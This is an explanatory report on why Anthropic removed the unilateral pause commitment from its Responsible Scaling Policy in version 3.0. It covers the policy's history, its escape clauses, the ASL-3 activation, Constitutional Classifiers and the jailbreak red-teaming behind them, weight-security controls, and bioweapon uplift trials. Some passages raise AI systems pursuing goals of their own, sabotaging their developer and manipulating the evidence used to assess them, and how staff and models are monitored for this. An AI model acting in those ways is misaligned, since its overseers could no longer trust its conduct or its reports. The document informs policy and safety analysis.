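# Anthropic leaders' case for dropping unilateral safety commitments in February 2026

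## The 2023 pledge: what Anthropic promised and which exceptions it kept

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, promised to stop training or releasing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. This promise was the core of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), recommends the most demanding safeguards to the whole industry, but Anthropic no longer commits to following them alone.

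Chief executive Dario Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, Slashdot's digest of a TIME story. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic's leaders did not feel that unilateral commitments made sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Amodei still ran the company at the end of November 2026, eleven days after its stock market debut (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

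Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. In 2023 he had helped METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, develop the idea for such policies. He began advising Anthropic on its own policy about a year after the company adopted it, and joined full time in January 2025. He is married to Daniela Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic with her brother Dario and others. Because Karnofsky is both one of the 2023 pledge's designers and an interested party, his account of its purpose is worth checking against what METR and Anthropic published at the time.

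### How an if-then commitment works

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published when the organisation was still called ARC Evals, is the founding description of the idea. A developer with an RSP states which AI capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep releasing models or making them more capable until those protections improve. "Scaling" here covers any increase in capability, whether from more computing power or better methods. The commitment has an if-then form: if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards have to be in place.

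METR used biological weapons as its example. If a language model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work, its developer would need controls tight enough that no user, inside or outside the company, could get that help. It would also need security good enough that nobody could steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run it without the controls. If the developer lacked the controls, it would have to refrain from using the model, even internally. If it lacked the security, it would have to lock down the weights as best it could and build no more models with such abilities until its security was good enough.

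Anthropic turned this into a rule with a threshold. Version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) sets the threshold at a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. The test compares what such people could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, given money and up to a year but no specialist knowledge at the start.

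The "then" consists of a deployment standard and a security standard. To meet the deployment standard, Anthropic had to have testers attack its safeguards and show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get seriously dangerous help with any consistency. To meet the security standard, it had to protect the model's weights against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees, but not against a state programme that targeted Anthropic specifically. It expected roughly 5 to 10 percent of its staff to work on security. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

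A second threshold in version 2.0 concerned AI systems that do AI research. A model would cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or by causing a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic defined "dramatic" as about two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, in one year. It estimated that over that period the computing power behind leading models had grown 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms were worth another factor of 2.8, and that improvements made after the main training run were worth another factor of 3. Together these multiply to about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress in one would be 35 squared, or about a thousandfold. For this threshold Anthropic required at least the same security standard, and it expected to also need protection against theft by states and a strong argument that the model was not pursuing goals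 of its own.

Anthropic calls these graded sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs), after the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) placed chess programs and 2018 language models at ASL-1. It placed Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities, but not reliably enough to be of practical use. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed an early ability to replicate on their own. Anthropic used "catastrophic" to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

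Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to do so before it trained its first ASL-3 model. It guessed that ASL-4 security would take new research and several years of planning. In announcing the policy, it also said that ASL-4 might require assurance methods that were still unsolved research problems. Anthropic had therefore made its future training depend on standards it had not written and did not know how to meet.

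### The wording on pausing

In version 1.0 Anthropic wrote that following the levels committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale "outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures for the relevant level. Anthropic had to have containment measures, which were mostly about security, ready before it trained an ASL-3 model, and deployment measures, such as a requirement that the model withstand attack by expert testers, ready before anyone used it.

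Anthropic planned to test a model for the next level's capabilities every three months, and also each time its effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more hardware. Anthropic meant to design the tests to trigger a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the danger point. A model that barely avoided the warning at one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still need 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach that point.

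If a model set off a warning and the containment measures were not ready, Anthropic had to pause training and analyse the risk. If the analysis confirmed that the model was close to the next level, training could not resume until the company had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the level, staff had to lock down the weights at once, and senior executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic could resume training without new safeguards only if the analysis showed that the test had been overly cautious, and the company then designed a new test and updated the policy. The company also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause.

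The October 2024 rewrite kept the promise but loosened the procedure. Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin, saying the science of testing could not yet support such a precise figure, and lengthened the interval from three months to six. It summed up the policy as a public promise that it would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

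When a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic could now begin with interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those measures were not enough, it had to withdraw the model from use or, where security was the problem, delete the weights. It expected such steps to be rare. For other models of equal or greater capability, Anthropic wrote that "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". Only security could hold up training, since Anthropic said in a footnote that it might continue without having met the deployment standard.

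Two smaller revisions followed in March and May 2025, according to Anthropic's version history. The second, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), was the last before version 3.0. In it, the company still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

TIME's 2026 story, as digested on Slashdot, describes a pledge never to train an AI system unless Anthropic could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* similarly says that, past a certain threshold, the company would stop training unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe.

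These summaries are broadly right but overstate the strength of the pledge. Anthropic promised particular safeguards and, from 2024, "acceptable" risk, which is much weaker than a guarantee or certainty. It could also start an ordinary training run without first proving anything about safeguards or knowing whether the model would cross a threshold, and test along the way. The closest version 1.0 comes to TIME's "never" is a statement of intent, in which Anthropic wrote that it meant "to avoid ever training a model that presents risks we aren't prepared to handle".

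People disagree about how binding the pledge was, but Anthropic, like TIME, emphasized the pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a 2023 statement prompted by the British government's interest in such policies, the company described the RSP as a set of protocols it was "unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

### What the designers wanted

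In February 2026, speaking for himself and not for METR, Karnofsky named three goals behind the original design. One was a forcing function, a rule that makes a company do safety work it would otherwise put off. By his account, a company that has publicly called it unsafe to train a certain kind of model without a certain protection will try hard to have that protection ready, mostly to avoid embarrassment, so the commitment never had to be ironclad.

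Karnofsky also wanted a testbed for regulation. Lawmakers find it easier to require a safeguard that several developers already use, or at least agree is important. Voluntary practice could set a minimum for the law if political will was strong, and might be the best available if it was weak. He also hoped developers would link their test results to concrete threats, so that people could share knowledge of the risks and agree on whether AI systems were becoming dangerous. A substantial voluntary pause without regulation was not a core goal. He thought it just about possible that a few developers far ahead of the rest might slow things down somewhat, but he did not base his case for RSPs on that.

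METR made the forcing function argument in 2023, when it argued that an RSP commits a developer to succeed at its protective measures if it wants to keep scaling. METR also described the testbed goal, using the same word, and this goal has the clearest result. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic, and reports that these frameworks served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. METR wrote less about shared knowledge, mostly expressing the hope that outsiders would compare and criticise different developers' policies.

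Karnofsky's account of pausing only loosely fits METR's 2023 page on RSPs. METR listed readiness to pause among the five components of a good policy. It recommended RSPs to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development, arguing that, with accurate enough tests, development would halt once dangerous capabilities appeared. For the most extreme capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, it suggested that a developer might commit to an indefinite pause. These passages are about each developer stopping at its own limit, so Karnofsky may be right that nobody was counting on a joint voluntary pause. But anyone who read the page in 2023 would reasonably have concluded that stopping was a large part of the purpose of RSPs.

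The same page supports him. After readers worried that METR was presenting RSPs as a substitute for regulation, it revised the page in October 2023 to make clear that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. The page also proposed an exception for developers whose rivals did not show similar restraint.

### The exceptions

METR worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones went ahead as fast as they could, which might make the world more dangerous. It proposed that a developer's policy could allow it to keep scaling past its own limits in some scenarios, an exception since known as the escape clause. The developer would first have to believe that other developers' scaling posed unacceptably high risks, and to have exhausted the other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive advocacy for regulation.

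To invoke the clause, the developer would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was doing so and that its scaling was no longer safe. It would also have to make clear that AI systems, including its own, already posed catastrophic risks. It would continue working with governments towards immediate limits on all developers, including itself.

Anthropic's first exception was far narrower. Under version 1.0, Anthropic "could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an extreme emergency. Its example was a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless it was stopped, and where AI would help with the defence. A commercial rival with weak safeguards does not fit that description. Anthropic would act only in consultation with government authorities and would make its case publicly as far as it could.

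In a footnote elsewhere in version 1.0, Anthropic came close to ruling out such a rival as an excuse. It measured the risk of its models against a world without other advanced AI systems, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It wrote that other companies' language models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

Thirteen months later the company took nearly the opposite line, again in a footnote. Anthropic wrote in version 2.0 that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This is an argument from marginal risk, the risk a developer adds to those others already create. If it did so, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall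 risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

Williams and Freund note that this was much broader than the emergency clause, and conclude that all of Anthropic's old commitments were conditional in principle. That seems right from October 2024 onwards, but too strong for the first thirteen months, when Anthropic would have had to amend the policy to release itself from a commitment just because a competitor was careless.

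The 2024 footnote was also laxer than METR's model. METR wanted a developer to exhaust its other options, including lobbying, before using the clause, whereas Anthropic promised to lobby while lowering its safeguards. The footnote also dropped version 1.0's requirement to consult with government. And when several companies train models of similar ability, ordinary competition can put one of them "on track to imminently pass" a threshold with weaker safeguards. Anthropic did keep one strict part of the older policy by still measuring the weapons threshold against the resources available in 2023. A dangerous rival could therefore give Anthropic a reason to lower its safeguards, but could not make Anthropic's own model count as harmless.

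Anthropic also kept the power to amend the policy when there was no emergency. Under version 1.0, the board of directors had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company describes as an external body. From 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, proposed changes, and the board approved them, again in consultation with the Trust. The Trust also received the company's reports on what its models could do and how it was protecting them. Neither version gave the Trust a veto over amendments. Anthropic had to publish any change before it took effect, but it did not need consent from anyone outside the company.

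In 2023 Anthropic expected most amendments to be incremental, such as adding a new level. In February 2026 it used the same amendment procedure to remove the commitment to pause, without invoking the escape clause. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that a situation in which it would have to stop while less careful developers continued "has not yet arisen", though it looked likely enough to prepare for.

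## What Anthropic's leaders say they learned from running the policy, 2024 to early 2026

Karnofsky bases most of his case for the rewrite on Anthropic's experience with the policy, which the company had worked under for nearly two and a half years by February 2026. He says the company was mainly fixing design flaws that had shown up in use. He does not think that today's AI systems pose a high risk of catastrophe, and he does not consider the poor prospects for regulation new. Anthropic's announcement puts more weight on politics but draws on much of the same experience.

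The timing complicates Karnofsky's account, because he began pushing for the change in February 2025, three months before Anthropic first applied its stronger safeguards to a model. He had already seen some of the preparations as an adviser, but events from May 2025 onwards can at most have strengthened a view he already held.

### The ASL-3 activation of May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had applied them to a model. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the policy's weapons threshold, and that doubt was enough to require the safeguards, although Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed them. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic wrote that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some tests related to weapons of mass destruction, and that some outside testers found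 it qualitatively different from anything they had tried before.

The closest thing to a direct measurement was a trial of bioweapons planning. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

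Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published alongside version 3.0, gives the results. The internet-only group scored 25 percent, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63 percent, plus or minus 13 points, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had set its ASL-3 threshold at 2.8 times the internet-only group's score, or 70 percent, which is within the margin of error. All participants made critical errors. With Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, the ratio was 1.70, and Anthropic left that model under the older ASL-2 safeguards.

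Anthropic designed its new deployment safeguards around universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably get a model to answer many requests it should refuse. Biosecurity experts had told the company that making biological weapons takes many skilled steps, which often fail, so an attacker would need to come back for help repeatedly. A single leaked fact therefore mattered much less, and Anthropic was most concerned about techniques that draw out detailed, accurate answers to most questions in a subject.

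The main defence was Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that monitor what users send Claude and what Claude writes back, and block dangerous exchanges as they happen. To train them, researchers drew up a "constitution" of prohibited, borderline and harmless uses, generated artificial examples of each, and taught the classifiers to tell them apart. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, hired firms to watch black markets for them, and exempted vetted customers with legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous biology.

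*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) had reported tests of the method four months earlier. Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version. None found a universal jailbreak that got answers to most of the target questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. The researchers graded answers by how many topics from a prepared list they covered and whether they offered concrete steps. With a later version, meant to be practical in a product, Claude refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7 percent more computing power to run.

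By the launch of Opus 4, testers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks against the defence, for which Anthropic said it had remedies. The company has kept inviting attacks and pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Since May 2025, on average more than 100 people a month have taken part, under non-disclosure agreements. Established outside organisations have also done some of the testing. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, thank the British and American governments' AI institutes and the non-profit FAR.AI for attacking versions of a successor system.

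Karnofsky counts all this as a partial success for the policy. He believes that without something very like the RSP, Anthropic's models would be easier to jailbreak on these subjects. Researchers gave the classifiers priority largely because of the policy. He thinks its effect on the rest of the company mattered even more. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into production systems and keep the cost down. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and make sure that partners selling access to Claude ran the same protections. Many of these people were busy and had their own ideas about what was dangerous. A public goal, and an officer responsible for it, got them to work together.

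He also values the account of its safeguards that Anthropic wrote for its board and the public. Gathering the evidence in one place showed staff where their defences were weakest. Later, when someone proposed loosening a protection, colleagues would point out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. The February 2026 *Risk Report* partly supports this, since Anthropic disclosed there that it had largely stopped monitoring conversations after the fact, a safeguard it had listed nine months earlier.

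Karnofsky is quite unsure whether protecting against jailbreaks on such a narrow range of subjects was worth the effort. He also doesn't count weapons made by novices among the most extreme dangers from AI. Outsiders can check that the classifiers exist and, to a degree, how well they resist attack, but only insiders are in a position to guess what Anthropic would have done without the policy.

The RSP got the company to build strong bioweapon classifiers, but the coordination he praises also had a large gap at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) recounts what Anthropic disclosed that August. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers, and nobody noticed. About 50,000 people had access, and the setting that turned off the blocking also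 turned off the logging. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse. But it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said that other such gaps had become more likely.

### What ASL-3 security meant

The other half of ASL-3 was protecting the model's weights from theft, and Karnofsky's verdict on that work is mixed. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Staff who needed access to the weights had to get a second person's approval each time, and company laptops would run only approved software. The most experimental control limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are very large files, so a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that limited speed, and security staff would have a better chance of noticing. About 5.2 percent of employees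 worked on security, near the bottom of the range Anthropic had expected to need.

Karnofsky thinks the policy made Anthropic improve its security faster, which he welcomes. He is less sure that the theft of model weights deserved so much of the attention, and accepts some blame for stressing it in the past. He worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack.

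Employees also disagreed about what the security standard required. Some thought it meant that even skilled technical staff with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others thought the standard did not cover such people, and he believes Anthropic could probably have met that easier goal without the bandwidth limits it imposed.

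Anthropic settled the matter on 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Opus 4. Until then, its standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated" insiders. It counted insiders as sophisticated, regardless of skill, if they had standing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic still listed its employees among the people it would guard against, but this now meant only those who could not get access to those systems.

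In the changelog, Anthropic said that the weapons threat involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to lead to this. The few employees able to steal the weights therefore made little difference to the risk. For AI that automates research, Anthropic was more worried about the model sabotaging the company from within.

This argument is reasonable for a thief who keeps the weights, but it does not address an insider who publishes them, which would give any number of people a model without safeguards. It is also in some tension with the activation report from the same month, in which Anthropic warned that anyone who stole the weights would gain the lasting, unrestricted access its weapons scenarios depend on.

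The timing also drew criticism. In the comments on Garrison Lovely's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), a reader objected that Anthropic had "quietly weakened its security requirements" about a week earlier. Lovely, a journalist, agreed and thought this was a more significant retreat than the one he had written about. The two public texts and their dates show that Anthropic narrowed a requirement days before it had to comply, though nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have met the older wording. Karnofsky believed the stricter reading was unrealistic, which makes it harder to see the change as a mere clarification.

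### Preparing for ASL-4 and ASL-5

Lovely's article was about ASL-4, the next level up. Anthropic had released a model under ASL-3 protections without keeping its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 first. A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated. The company later added that it had defined which capabilities would require ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered detailed tests to detect when a model was getting close to that level.

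Anthropic had dropped that promise two months earlier, in version 2.1. It wrote that capability thresholds do not come in neat levels, and that it would instead reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The revision also added a threshold called CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. It split the two tests in the threshold for automated AI research into separate thresholds, AI R&D-4 for replacing an entry-level researcher and AI R&D-5 for dramatically speeding up AI progress.

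Anthropic never specified in much detail what it would do at CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5. Karnofsky says people generally took the policy to mean that Anthropic would have to protect the weights against state-backed attackers, and perhaps make the models robust to those attackers' jailbreaks. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing both thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have these protections ready by then, so he thought Anthropic would have to stop developing AI, possibly for years, or restrict its models so heavily for security that the effect would be much the same.

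RAND, an American research institute, rates a developer's security on a scale from SL1, which is enough to stop amateurs, to SL5. A developer at SL3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and one at SL4 can probably stop the routine operations of the world's most capable state hackers. SL5 is meant to stop the operations those hackers give top priority. Anthropic quotes RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

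However, in version 3.0 Anthropic recommends security only roughly in line with SL4, even for AI that could dramatically accelerate research. Anthropic assumes that an industry-wide safety regime might bind the most dangerous attackers, in which case developers would not need to defend against them. A company acting alone could not count on that, so the comparison with SL5 is fair, but it does not show that SL4 was out of reach. The only evidence readers have for that is Karnofsky's estimate, and Anthropic has not published the planning behind it.

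Another obstacle, besides security, was that a developer at these levels would need to show that a very capable AI system was not pursuing dangerous goals of its own. Karnofsky says some key dangers may appear only in highly advanced systems, which makes them hard to study beforehand. He thinks researchers might come to understand the problem very well, perhaps with AI's help, but might equally end up with an educated guess. A company therefore cannot sensibly promise to solve it by a set date.

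Karnofsky says these requirements were daunting and abstract, and did not motivate people the way ASL-3 had. Staff could gamble on long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or they could improve security gradually and hope that slow AI progress or a government-imposed pause would keep them from ever having to meet the requirements. He concludes that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable.

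Karnofsky's more serious charge is that the policy put the people assessing a model under enormous pressure to find that it lacked the dangerous ability, or that the safeguards were on course to be strong enough. They knew that if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5, the policy would oblige it to pause or slow down alone. This could do the company great damage, and Karnofsky saw little benefit to the public in return. He does not think Anthropic ever made an unreasonable call, but he says he felt the pressure.

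Only insiders can testify to this. The admission is more believable because it is uncomfortable for a company adviser to make, although it also helps his case for removing the penalty. His assurance that no call was unreasonable deserves less trust because, by his own account, the people making the calls had a strong motive to see them as reasonable.

Outsiders have examined at least one related judgement, Anthropic's conclusion in the February 2026 *Risk Report* that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section with access to some non-public material and found the conclusion inadequately supported, citing significant problems with the rigour of the argument. The conclusion may still be right, but Anthropic published it together with version 3.0, when a finding of danger would no longer have forced it to pause. A company that sells AI models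 has reasons to find them safe whether or not it has promised to pause, so one could take Karnofsky's story as an argument for having someone else judge the risk.

### The grey zone

Karnofsky also wrote that nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still could not make a good case that the risk was low, and it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, a situation he calls the grey zone.

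Anthropic's models get test scores that suggest they could be dangerous, but the company says it cannot translate those scores into the help a real attacker would get over months of work. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 0.91 on one long virology task, above the 0.8 mark Anthropic had set for ASL-3. On multiple-choice virology questions, its models score 48 percent, compared with 22 percent for human experts. Anthropic does not know how skilled the attackers would be, and its tests use safer stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. Experts also disagree about how much depends on practical skills that people learn only in the lab.

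The best public evidence about bench work is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. A random half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

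The participants worked alone and were given no protocols. Their only teaching was in safety and a short course on using AI models. Using harmless materials, they had to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

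Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), so there was no sign of a benefit on the main measure. The AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells, 68.8 percent compared with 55.3 percent, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

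These numbers are easy to overinterpret in either direction. Hong and colleagues designed their study expecting success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model, which a determined attacker surely would. The researchers warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

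Hong and colleagues' study is probably the well-resourced randomised trial that Karnofsky said had "results forthcoming". Anthropic also says it supported an extensive laboratory trial with ambiguous results. Hong and colleagues thank four Anthropic employees for help with design and operations, and part of their funding came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The models they used included Opus 4, which had prompted ASL-3. However, they dated their paper 18 February 2026, six days before Karnofsky called his trial's results forthcoming, and neither he nor Anthropic named the study. If he meant a different trial, its results might lead to a different conclusion.

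If it is the same trial, it supports what he says about the grey zone. It also illustrates Anthropic's complaint that such studies finish too late. The last session was in August 2025, and by the time the results came out Anthropic had released several stronger models. But some of the uncertainty comes from Anthropic's own choices. Anthropic did not repeat its bioweapons planning trial with Opus 4.6. Since Opus 4 it has required ASL-3 safeguards for every model of similar or greater ability, and kept the expensive trials for weaker models that might not need them. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but it yields little of the evidence about the strongest models that Anthropic would need to persuade anyone else.

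Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and competitors to act as well. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that would come early enough to prevent serious risk, yet late enough for a campaign for worldwide action to have a realistic chance. Kaplan gave a similar account to TIME, which summarised it as Anthropic expecting a bright red line and finding a fuzzy gradient. Karnofsky fears that a company that paused somewhere along that gradient would seem to be raising a false alarm.

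This is a strong objection to using thresholds to persuade people, but a weaker one to using them as a rule for Anthropic itself. When the company was unsure in May 2025, it assumed the worst, as the old policy required, and put the safeguards in place. The grey zone becomes a problem for the rule only at the higher levels, where assuming the worst would mean stopping. The difficulty then is how much Anthropic would have to give up to be cautious, and better measurement would not necessarily reduce that.

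Chris Painter, METR's policy director, draws the opposite conclusion from the idea that danger grows gradually. He told TIME that without thresholds that act as tripwires, there could be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger keeps rising but no single moment sets off an alarm. By this reasoning, gradual danger makes a fixed line more important, even if nobody can prove that the line is in exactly the right place.

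The activation of ASL-3 offers some evidence for each side. It produced a moment of alarm when Kaplan told TIME that, according to Anthropic's modelling, someone might be able to use the model to make something like COVID. But nine months later, by Anthropic's own account, talk of AI safety had still made little progress in the US federal government. Later events are closer to what Painter feared. The Next Web reports that by August 2026 Anthropic had rewritten its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and it now covers only AI that can substitute for scarce human experts. Anthropic said that its models might already give such attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold.

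## The decision of February 2026: what version 3.0 removed and added

Karnofsky thought Anthropic had been using one list of thresholds and safeguards for three jobs: to recommend what would make AI safe worldwide, to assess its own risks in public, and to push the company to get its safeguards ready. In version 3.0 he gave each job its own part of the policy. Industry-wide recommendations do the first job, and Risk Reports do the second. For the third, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it grades itself against.

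In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), his account of the rewrite, Karnofsky says the biggest change is the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. "Implied" is an understatement, because Anthropic had explicitly promised to pause, apart from the escape clause.

### Old rules and new rules

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Use interim measures or withdraw the model; pause training of equal or stronger models until security is ready | No general duty to pause; delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
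| Doubt about a threshold | Act as though the model has crossed it | No equivalent rule; discuss the evidence in a Risk Report |
| AI research thresholds | Replacing an entry-level researcher; dramatically speeding up AI progress | Only the second, meaning two years of progress in one |
| Security against state hackers | Required at the higher research threshold | Recommended to the whole industry |
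| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate threshold | A separate threshold |
| Public reporting | Summaries of internal reports when a model comes out | A Risk Report every three to six months on all public models and some internal ones |
| Who decides to go ahead | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role |

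Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had in place. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors had nothing similar. In their account, it now starts from weaker ones and will adopt the stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. They also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even its remaining unilateral commitments.

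Version 3.0 also removed two duties that would have mattered in a pause. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to write internal procedures for stopping training and run exercises on them. It also had to notify the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic gave no reason for removing radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, or for no longer mentioning cyberattacks, which it had been assessing. Anthropic still covers all of these risks in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document it wrote to comply with California law.

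The main addition is the Risk Report. For each threat, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, and state whether it has crossed a threshold in its recommendations for the industry and whether it meets the safeguards recommended there. It must also explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. The same requirements apply to models used only by its own staff if they pose significant extra risks. Any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this condition. Anthropic must publish a discussion of such an internal model within 30 days of deciding that it qualifies.

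### What Anthropic promises and what it recommends

Version 3.0 centres on a four-row table. The rows cover AI that helps novices make known chemical or biological weapons, AI that helps expert teams make new ones far worse than COVID-19, AI in a position to carry out high-stakes sabotage, and AI that automates research. For each, Anthropic sets out its own plan in one column and its recommendation to all developers in the next.

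In the first row the columns nearly coincide. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones, and expects that this will go on meeting the recommendation. The columns are furthest apart in the last row, which applies to AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. The threshold could in principle cover energy, robotics or weapons research, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research. Here it recommends that a developer make a strong argument for three conclusions:

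- No user, even one with the backing of a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the developer's products or by stealing the model's weights.
- Malicious insiders with the highest level of access, up to and including the chief executive, gain no significant help in causing one either.
- The model has no dangerous goals, or is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own.

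Anthropic adds that by this stage AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment. A developer would then have to consider whether the systems being assessed had manipulated the evidence.

Under its own plan for the same row, Anthropic will fund "moonshot" research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It will keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of trouble, including suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It will examine Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by studying the model's internal workings, and expand its own attack testing until it finds more jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. It will publish the findings in its Risk Reports.

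The plan mostly lists activities rather than the results in the recommendation, so Anthropic could finish every project and still have a model whose weights a state could steal or whose goals nobody understood. The company acknowledges this, writing that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

The plan is also less firm than its wording suggests. Each item begins with "we will", but according to a footnote, the column only summarises commitments made elsewhere. Most come from the Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". In version 2.2, by contrast, Anthropic required itself to have security against state hackers at this threshold. It also promised, at the lower research threshold that no longer exists, a written case that it had reduced the risk from models with goals of their own to an acceptable level.

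### When Anthropic must still delay

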